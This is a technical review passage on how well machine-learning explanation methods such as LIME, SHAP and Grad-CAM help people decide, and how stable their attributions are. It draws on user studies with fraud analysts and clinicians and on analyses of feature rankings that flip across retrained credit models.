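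Grad-CAM still did worse than similar photos when Nguyen and colleagues tested machine learning researchers in a small follow-up. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar photos were right 77%. No researcher worked without an explanation, so the follow-up doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

### Fraud analysts, tested twice

Online retailers often send transactions to human analysts when their fraud model is uncertain. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional analysts and a retailer's real model. The analysts judged some transactions from the data alone, some with the model's score as well, and some with both the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six features chosen by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which adds up how a tree model's prediction changes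 at each split.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, on transactions that were new to them, and made these main changes:

- Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, as in the retailer's real data, where Jesus and colleagues had raised it to half.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.
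- Two placebo conditions showed randomly chosen features, or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

The revenue measure divides the losses from wrong decisions by the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced. A legitimate purchase of 100 dollars counts as 400, because the customer will probably return. Blocking it loses 80 dollars on average, while letting through a fraud of the same size loses 300. (The paper gives the weight for fraud as −3, but the formula for losses needs +3.)

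| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
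| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The score made analysts faster in both 2021 and 2022. In 2021 it also made them less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. In 2022 it made them more accurate, but explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down significantly. Random features did about as well as real explanations, which suggests that their content hardly mattered.

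Accuracy is misleading at the real fraud rate. Approving every purchase would be 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, it would lose about 13% of revenue, which is worse than any condition.

The change in the fraud rate can't fully explain why the score helped in one study and hurt in the other. With the score, analysts caught 25% of the fraud in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and they blocked 20% of legitimate purchases in 2021 and 12% in 2022. The share of fraud caught and the share of legitimate purchases blocked don't depend on how common fraud is, unless analysts change their behaviour because they expect more or less of it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts do this, but so many things changed between the studies that nobody can separate their effects.

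The two studies conflict less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues imply in the later one. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

The times also need careful interpretation, because Amarasinghe and colleagues add ten minutes for every transaction referred to a senior colleague. With the score, analysts referred 2.2% of transactions instead of 5.9%. If the reported averages include the penalty, as the method implies, the drop in referrals accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP the first explanation and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations over the course of the study.

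Neither study found a significant difference in accuracy between the three attribution methods, but Jesus and colleagues noticed that LIME's explanations were repetitive. They used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and the most common feature appeared in 90% of them, compared with 45% for TreeInterpreter. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated analysts in the same setting, and LIME did worse than the other two methods when the analysts saw only the explanation. The paper suggests that a feature listed for nearly every transaction does little to help distinguish fraud from legitimate purchases.

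### Clinicians with right and wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw image explanations, which could have exposed the bias, their accuracy still fell by 9 points, which was not significantly different from the drop without explanations.

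A study of brain scans published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 found that rejecting correct AI advice (underreliance) did more harm than accepting wrong advice. According to the abstract of the 2024 preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. In separate sessions, each person read every scan once with no AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

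A summary by Yesil (2026), *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, adds that the advice was right in 80% of cases and gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy. If doctors were right 80% of the time without AI, that ratio would raise their accuracy to 88%. But the ratio compares accuracy with correct, annotated advice to accuracy without AI, so it mixes the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction and leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong. Measuring the effect of the annotations requires comparing AI advice with and without them, over all cases.

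A smaller study made that comparison for SmoothGrad. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. Adding the maps led to about 7 more correct readings out of 875, which was not a significant difference. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

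In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues also found a large gain from predictions alone. The model's predictions cut ten sonographers' average error in estimating the age of a pregnancy from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations compared each image with typical examples, so this study isn't a test of attribution methods.

The timing and form of an explanation can also affect how much people rely on the AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Showing explanations before people had formed their own view made them rely more on the AI. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that, when language models wrote the explanations, step-by-step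 reasoning worked best for radiologists, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Some positive results come from studies that couldn't have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would have raised accuracy, even an explanation unrelated to the model.

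### Satisfaction, trust and accuracy

Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation, trust is how far they believe the model, and accuracy is how often they decide correctly. These can differ, as they did for the fraud analysts, who said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, but did not make better decisions. They were also less confident when shown random or irrelevant features, so they could tell that those explanations were worse, but they didn't pass on more transactions to senior colleagues.

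Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points, so the ratings did not reliably predict which explanations helped. In the HIVE studies, people said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 points more accurate, and they required a larger margin for riskier uses. They also rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores.

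Preferences can still matter when deciding how to present an explanation. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people standing in for patients were more satisfied than physicians with explanations of what would have changed the result. This is a reason to offer patients such explanations, but it doesn't show that they understand the model better.

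### Why computed scores don't predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues compared each method's utility with its deletion score and found no sign that more faithful maps were more useful. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores, including the pointing game and IoU. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and most of the others were close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction.

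The computed scores may still be useful despite these results. With six methods on one task, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so Colin and colleagues could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The deletion score is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues used only photos that the classifier got right, so they didn't test whether well-placed maps help people catch its errors.

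A faithful map may still not be useful, however, because it may be too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity by how well each map compressed as an image file, and on wolves and huskies the simplest maps were the most useful. Complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes, where the maps were no more complicated than on the other tasks.

Their preferred explanation is that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which properties of those parts matter. Snow behind a wolf is obvious once a map highlights it, but when a map highlights a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the model responded to its shape, size or colour. The highlighted regions looked more alike between the two classes in the fox task than in the other two tasks, which supports this explanation. But the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in many other ways.

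Computed scores may also measure something other than what people want to know. Deletion tracks the probability of one class, while someone checking a label often wants to know why the model chose it over a similar one. Elisha and colleagues propose removing the highlighted regions and tracking the difference between the two classes' probabilities. This is closer to what people had to judge in the four-way HIVE task, although nobody has shown that the new score predicts how well people do on the task.

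Finally, people may learn nothing new from a faithful explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model used the same signals as the analysts. If so, a list of those signals would be correct but would not change the analysts' decisions.

### What a null result shows

A result that isn't significant may mean that the explanation has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. In the second fraud study, the 90% margin of error for a difference in accuracy between two conditions was about 4 percentage points either way, so a large gain is unlikely. But each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the margin for the share of fraud caught was about 13 points. Analysts caught 49% with the score alone and 38 to 41% with explanations, a drop that is within the margin and may be due to chance. Both margins treat the decisions as independent, although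 the same three people made them all.

A null result also applies only to the task, the users and the cases in the study. The fraud analysts saw only transactions the model was uncertain about, and they got no feedback that might have taught them when to trust an explanation. The same attributions could help a developer find a faulty feature, as LIME did with the newsgroup classifier. Neither a null result nor a gain in accuracy shows whether an attribution is faithful.

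Anyone planning such a test should decide in advance how large an effect would justify showing explanations. A bank would need about 900 independent decisions with explanations and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. If a few loan officers make all the decisions, the bank will need more decisions, and it still won't know whether other officers would respond the same way.

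## Whether an explanation survives resampling and retraining

The experiments with students and fraud analysts used one explanation per case, but rerunning the same software or retraining the model might have produced a different one. An attribution is stable if rerunning the method, altering the input very slightly or retraining the model changes it little. Each of these needs its own test, because a changed attribution may be an error or may correctly describe a changed model.

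### Rerunning the method on the same model

The simplest test keeps the model and the input fixed and changes only the random seed. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs of LIME on one case from a breast cancer dataset, each selecting five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. LIME draws new altered inputs on every run, so the penalty that keeps its list short can include a borderline feature in one run and drop it in the next. Drawing more inputs helps, but the analyst can't know how many are enough without repeating the run.

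*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) separately measures whether repeated runs select the same features and whether they give each feature similar coefficients. If income is selected in every run but its coefficient ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, LIME does well on the first index and badly on the second.

SHAP has the same problem when it fills in unknown features from a random sample of the data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* explained each case five times, each time with a new sample of 100 rows. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset with ten features per borrower, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The study allowed for every subset of the ten features, so most of the variation probably came from the choice of the 100 rows. On German Credit, the same type of network kept its usual top feature in about 96% of runs. Even confident predictions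 sometimes had unstable explanations.

An analyst can make SHAP more repeatable by replacing the random rows with cluster centres that summarise the data. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also changed the value function, so the more consistent explanations described a different quantity. For a decision tree on the same credit data, 89% of the explanations using cluster centres had a top three that differed from the full-data explanation by more than the study's threshold, compared with 6% of those using random rows.

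### Changing the input slightly

Two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar should usually get the same explanation. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced infidelity, also defined maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution φ within a distance r of the input x:

max ‖φ(x*) − φ(x)‖ over all x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ r

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) instead divided the change in the attribution by the change in the input.

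The function from the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), shows how much methods can differ in sensitivity. At x = 0.99 with r = 0.02, the output can change by at most 0.02, but the gradient can drop from 1 to 0 because the function bends at x = 1. The gradient's maximum sensitivity is therefore 1, compared with 0.02 for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and 0.04 for SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2. Many deep networks have a large number of such bends, and Ghorbani and colleagues found in 2019 that small changes to an input could alter a network's attributions considerably.

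The analyst draws nearby inputs at random, checks that the prediction barely changes, and records the largest change in the attribution. Random draws can miss the worst point, so the result is a lower bound on the true maximum. For LIME and SHAP, the analyst should keep the random seed fixed so that variation between runs doesn't add to the measured change.

A low sensitivity doesn't make an attribution faithful. A method that gave every feature the same score for every input would have a perfect sensitivity of 0. Some models' outputs also change abruptly, and a faithful attribution should change with them. For example, a credit model with a cut-off at a debt-to-income ratio of 40% treats ratios of 39.9% and 40.1% differently.

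People can also manipulate attributions deliberately while leaving the predictions almost unchanged, as Sarpong and Commey note.

### Why income and debt-to-income ratio trade places

Suppose a bank's model uses income, x₁, and debt-to-income ratio, x₂. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the bank has reversed the sign of the ratio so that high values favour approval. Two training runs produce these models:

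A = 1.2·x₁ + 0.8·x₂

B = 0.8·x₁ + 1.2·x₂

An applicant at (−1, −1) gets a score of −2 from both. The SHAP values are (−1.2, −0.8) for A and (−0.8, −1.2) for B, so a rejection letter would list income as the main reason under A and debt under B. (Conditional SHAP would narrow the gap to −1.03 against −0.97, but the order would still flip.)

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) say in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the correlation between these two features in lending data typically has a strength of 0.7 to 0.85. At 0.85, the scores from A and B typically differ by only about 0.2, while the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9. The training data therefore give little reason to prefer one model to the other, and small random differences between training runs can determine which one the bank gets.

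Boosted trees, which many lenders use, can widen the gap between the two features. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first trees happen to split on income, they capture most of the information that income shares with the debt ratio, so later splits on the ratio reduce the error less. With a different random sample of rows, the first trees could split on the ratio instead. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) identifies this as an important cause of unstable SHAP rankings, though not the only one.

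In an idealised calculation by Caraker and colleagues, the model uses the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but in their experiments the ratio was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. A random forest trains its trees independently, so using a feature in one tree does not make other trees favour it. The two features have nearly equal importance, but small differences can still reverse their order.

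### A proof that no ranking fits every training run

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove a theorem about global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over many cases. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j more importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that retraining could produce.
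- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. Despite the name, this isn't the sum property.

Suppose training can produce both model A, which gives income more importance than the debt ratio, and model B, which does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. If income comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to B, and if the debt ratio comes first, it is unfaithful to A. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful to both models. The proof was verified in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

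The proof depends entirely on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of two features. It doesn't mention correlation, but correlation between features is a common reason the assumption holds. If two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher equally often across retrained models. The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model, though the separate limits found by Bilodeau and colleagues apply there.

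Real features are seldom so evenly matched. In a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order of importance in 48% of comparisons between training runs. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

Their paper opens with a case in which income and debt-to-income ratio each rank first in about half of 20 training runs. But in their artificial credit data, where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped only 8% of the time. They found no unstable pairs in real Lending Club loans.

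### How often rankings flip

To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, using different random seeds. They examined pairs of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5 and counted a dataset as unstable if the less common order of any pair occurred in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

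The survey doesn't support the paper's opening statement that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, because a dataset counts even if only two minor features swap places. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could cross the threshold by chance. If the less common order has a true frequency of 5%, a pair has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold in 20 models. With 50 such pairs, if they were independent, the chance of at least one crossing would be 98%. The 68% figure is therefore not clearly the lower bound that Caraker and colleagues say it is.

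The top of a ranking can be much steadier than the middle. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of them. A column showing whether the customer had used revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

The overall agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was still 0.9775, where 1 means identical rankings. It was high partly because some columns describe very rare events and reliably rank near the bottom. The column that ranked last in all 100 models marked an eight-month payment delay that applied to only two accounts.

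The choice of measure can change which model's explanations look most stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. The linear model had the most stable ranking of all the features, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree model. But the tree models had the most stable top five features, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76. A neural network's index was 0.38, which means two training runs typically shared only two or three of their top five features.

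### Testing for flips and averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose testing for flips with at least five retrained models. For each correlated pair, the analyst computes the difference in importance in every model, then divides the average difference by its standard error:

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and M is the number of models. They call a pair of features unstable if Z is below 1.96. Suppose that subtracting the value for debt ratio from the value for income gives 0.06, −0.04, 0.03, −0.05 and 0.02 across five models. The average is then 0.004, s is 0.047 and Z is 0.19, so the pair is unstable.

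A high Z is less reassuring than they suggest. They state that when Z is above 1.96, about 2.5% of models or fewer will reverse the order, apart from an error that shrinks as M grows. But by their formula, this share is approximately Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At Z = 1.96, it is 19% for five models and 35% for 25. The test shows whether the analyst knows the average order, not whether one model's ranking would survive retraining. Reporting the share of models with each order would show directly how often a ranking survives.

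The retrained models also have to differ from one another. XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, ignores the seed unless it samples rows or columns, and by default it uses all of them, although the paper gives 80% of rows as the default. The paper's sample code changes only the seed, so it would train the same model 25 times. The test cases should stay the same across retrained models. On the breast cancer data, using one fixed test set reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

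For unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH, which averages each feature's importance over 25 or more independently trained models. Averaging over models A and B gives income and the debt ratio equal importance, so DASH reports a tie, giving up completeness to gain stability. With real models the averages are never exactly equal, so the analyst still needs a rule, such as the Z test, to decide when to call two features tied.

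On artificial data, the order of correlated features flipped 16 to 19% of the time with single models and 3 to 4% with averages of 25. The two tumour measurements were harder to separate and still flipped 29.8% of the time. By the paper's formula, reducing that to 5% would take about 120 models. (The paper also reports no flips for averages of 50 models, probably because there were only 50 models to draw from and therefore only one possible average.)

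An average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. If the bank uses model A, a letter saying that income and debt counted equally would misdescribe the decision, because income contributed −1.2 and debt −0.8. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting a deployed model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

### Same prediction, different type of model

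A bank may also replace its model with an equally accurate one of another type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) compared four tree models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. The average correlation between SHAP rankings was 0.68 for pairs of tree models and 0.42 for a tree model paired with the logistic regression.

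Interactions between features explain part of this difference. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the values of the other features. A tree model can learn that a high debt ratio matters more when income is low, so the SHAP value for debt can depend on income too.

For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both types of model rated as high risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the logistic regression. However, the models may have given these defendants very different scores, because two models count as agreeing even if one gives a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99.

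The study also used different software for the two types of model, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so different baselines or output scales could account for some of the gap. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to both types on five datasets, the gap was 0.08 instead of 0.26. The smaller gap is consistent with this explanation, but LIME's local linear fit may also hide real differences, and five datasets are a small sample.

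Neural networks fit the pattern less well. Their rankings correlated almost as strongly with those of tree or linear models (0.51 on average) as with each other (0.55).

The study's main evidence is a controlled comparison of models trained on identical data. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, with no variation, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. But the models used default settings, under which the seed has no effect on XGBoost, so the first comparison was probably between a model and an exact copy of itself. It therefore doesn't show that retraining leaves explanations unchanged.

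### An error in the explanation or a difference between models

Both SHAP lists for the rejected applicant are correct. Raising income by one unit adds 1.2 to the score in A and 0.8 in B, so an attribution method that returned the same list for both would hide a real difference. Caraker and colleagues make the same point when they say their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP.

An analyst can find out how much of an observed change comes from the explanation method by retraining the model with the explainer's seed fixed, then rerunning the explainer on one fixed model. In a test like this on the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found 380 unstable pairs out of 435 when they retrained a neural network, but only 47 when they reran KernelSHAP on a single network. Using 200 background rows instead of 50 reduced the 47 to 18. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between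 the networks.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations on its two small datasets, while rerunning SHAP caused more on its two large ones.

Thackshanaramana argues that different models do not simply offer complementary views of the same data, because their disagreement is concentrated in certain cases. When the explanations from four models had an average correlation above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the correlation was below 0.5. But we would also expect this pattern if the models treated most people alike and differed on a few. Thackshanaramana concedes that somebody choosing between models for a particular dataset might find the disagreement informative.

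How much instability matters depends on whether the question is about the data or the model, as does the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP. A ranking that reverses when the model is retrained is poor evidence that income predicts default better than the debt ratio does, but it can still correctly show a rejected applicant what the deployed model did.

Fairness audits can involve questions about a single model or about the procedure that trains it. Caraker and colleagues argue that when a stand-in for a protected characteristic is correlated with another, equally important feature, the result of a single-model audit is a coin flip that doesn't depend on how much the model actually relies on the stand-in. But if retraining changes how much the model relies on the stand-in, the audit result should change too. An auditor of the deployed model should examine that model and repeat the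 audit whenever the bank retrains it, while auditing the bank's training procedure requires results from many models.

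## Deciding what to do when explanations conflict

A bank that gets two different attributions for the same refused loan still has to send the applicant one explanation. In their follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues studied how 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, choose between conflicting explanations. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations of a network trained on the COMPAS data. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on and why.

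### How people choose now

In 38% of these cases, participants answered "it depends". Otherwise they tended to pick the same few methods, choosing KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time but gradient times input only 7.0%. The preference for SHAP was stronger in industry (80%) than in universities (60%).

Thirty-three percent of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as the theory behind it or how recent its paper was. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition, and in 23%, that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Few of these reasons bear on whether an explanation described the network correctly. Participants saw only bar charts and couldn't run the network, so they had no way to test the explanations.

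Choosing an explanation by intuition can hide a fault that the explanation should reveal. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on race, someone who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong could miss the problem.

The survey also asked what people do when explanations disagree at work. Of the 14 practitioners who had run into this, seven used personal rules, such as picking their favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 (95% confidence interval about 60% to 96%), but the paper wrongly describes it as a share of all survey participants.

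One of the "it depends" answers was better than any of the rules. The participant said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the case with a baseline individual or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour.

### One refused loan, step by step

Steps 2 and 3 below correspond to a short protocol that Sarpong and Commey propose for investigating a disagreement. The other steps follow from the evidence on what attributions can and can't show.

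1. State the question that the explanation has to answer.
2. Check that both methods explain the same output, with the same features, value function and baseline.
3. Rerun each method with more samples to rule out sampling error.
4. If running the model on an edited input would answer the question, do that.
5. Test the remaining methods for the intended use.
6. Report any disagreement that is left.

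Suppose the bank adds a penalty to its score:

f = 3·x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(x₃, x₄)

As before, x₁ is savings in units of 10,000 dollars and x₂ is years in the current job. The new features are x₃, which is 1 if the applicant has recent late payments, and x₄, which is 1 if the applicant's debts are high. Either problem lowers the score by 2 points, and having both lowers it by the same amount. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 3.5.

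An applicant with 2,000 dollars, three years in the job, late payments and high debts has x = (0.2, 3, 1, 1) and scores 1.6, so the bank refuses the loan. An analyst runs occlusion with a baseline of zero, then SHAP with a typical applicant as the baseline. The typical applicant has x = (0.5, 3.5, 0, 0) and scores 5.

| Feature | Occlusion, zero | Occlusion, typical applicant | SHAP, typical applicant |
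|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Years in job | +3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| High debts | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 3.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 |

The first and last columns conflict on every feature. Job tenure, for example, counts strongly in the applicant's favour in one column and against the applicant in the other.

The letter should explain why this application scored lower than a typical one, so the typical applicant is the right baseline. The bank has to choose the baseline before it looks at any results. If it used the average approved applicant instead, who has $6,000 in savings and five years in the job, the attributions would be −1.2 for savings and −2 for job tenure, and tenure would become the main reason.

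**The same output and baseline.** Both methods explain the score and use the same four features, but their baselines differ. Rerunning occlusion with the typical applicant as the baseline gives the middle column, which matches SHAP on savings and job tenure. The methods still disagree on late payments and debts.

Sampling error can make explanations conflict. With four features, the bank can compute SHAP exactly from 16 combinations. If it had sampled ten random orders instead, each order would have given all 2 points to whichever problem came first. A seven-to-three split would give one problem −1.4 and the other −0.6, and a split at least that uneven occurs about a third of the time. The bank could then have named one problem as the main reason by chance.

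The remaining difference between the methods is real. Both now replace features in the same way, so by the theorem of Herbinger and colleagues, the difference must come from an interaction between features. Occlusion removes only one problem at a time, so the penalty remains because of the other problem.

**Direct queries.** The applicant will also want to know what to change, and the bank can find out by running the model on edited applications:

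| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | Refuse |
| No late payments | 1.6 | Refuse |
| Lower debts | 1.6 | Refuse |
| No late payments and lower debts | 3.6 | Lend |
| One more year in the job | 2.6 | Refuse |
| Another 10,000 dollars in savings | 4.6 | Lend |

SHAP gives its two largest scores to late payments and debts, but fixing only one of them would not help the applicant. A real model might have 20 features, which make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A computer can check these quickly, but larger combinations soon become too many to check.

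**Testing for the intended use.** For the letter, a useful test is to replace each method's top two features with the typical applicant's values. Replacing SHAP's top two raises the score from 1.6 to 3.6, while replacing occlusion's top two, savings and job tenure, raises it only to 3.0, so SHAP is the better choice for the letter. If the bank uses a trained model instead of a known formula, it should also do a dry run with a planted column, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

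The model doesn't determine how to divide the 2 points between late payments and debts. SHAP splits them equally by convention, so the bank should report the two problems as a shared penalty of 2 points and not rank one above the other.

### Averaging and voting

Averaging conflicting attributions can give a misleading explanation. For the refused loan, averaging the last two columns of the first table gives −0.9 for savings and −0.5 for each of the other features. This makes savings the main reason for the refusal, although the applicant lost more points through the penalty. The averaged scores add up to −2.4, which is neither the gap to the typical applicant nor the effect of any change to the application.

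Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, propose converting each method's scores to ranks and averaging them, with more weight given to the methods that agree most with the others. One way they measure agreement between two methods is to find the cases that the first method explains most similarly to the case in question, then check whether the second method also explains them similarly to that case.

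Weighting methods by their average agreement with the others gives extra weight to near-duplicates. Suppose the bank uses two nearly identical methods that have an agreement of 1 with each other and 0.2 with a third method. The average agreement is 0.6 for each of the first two and 0.2 for the third, so the third method's weight falls from a third under equal weighting to a seventh. It loses weight because the bank ran two versions of the same method, even if it was the only one with a suitable baseline.

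Pirie and colleagues tested the method on neural networks for eight datasets. It matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven datasets when explaining single predictions, but offered no improvement for global explanations. To score an explanation, they used it to weight the features of a nearest-neighbour predictor, which predicts from the five most similar cases, and checked how well that predictor did. This measures whether the highlighted features are useful for predicting the outcome, but the neural network may have used different ones.

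They also consider it an advantage that their neighbour-based measure stayed fairly stable on film reviews with 500 features, where the overlap in top features often fell almost to zero. But anyone who reads only the top features needs to know about that lack of overlap, and a measure that barely reflects it could give false reassurance.

Averaging explanations is appropriate when the differences between them are noise, as they are between runs of the same sampling method. It also makes sense across retrained models if the question is about the training procedure. If two methods measure different quantities, the average of their results isn't a measure of either one.

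### Training a model so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. During training, they reward the network for accurate predictions and for agreement between two attribution methods:

loss = (1 − λ)·prediction error − λ·[ μ·Spearman + (1 − μ)·Pearson ]

The two methods are the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, because training needs differentiable attributions. Spearman is the correlation between their rankings, Pearson is the correlation between their scores, and λ sets the weight given to agreement. The paper's formula adds the correlations, but because training minimizes the loss, that would reward disagreement. The formula here subtracts them, which is presumably the intended form.

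The method raised agreement on three tabular datasets. On California housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the training, rose from 56%, just above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

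To check that the explanations had not become meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random feature in its top five in 11.8% of cases with normal training and 9.1% with training for agreement. Random rankings would have done so in more than 98% of cases. This shows that the explanations still separate useless features from useful ones, but not that they rank the useful ones correctly.

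The networks also became more nearly linear, but when the team made networks more linear by another technique, agreement hardly improved. The bank's original score, 3·x₁ + x₂, suggests one reason. It is linear, so its gradient at one point equals its average gradient along a path, yet the gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline ranked different features first. If training raised the weight on savings from 3 to 6, both methods would rank savings first, but only because the model now relied more on savings. The study didn't compare which features the trained networks used, so it's unclear whether they changed in this way.

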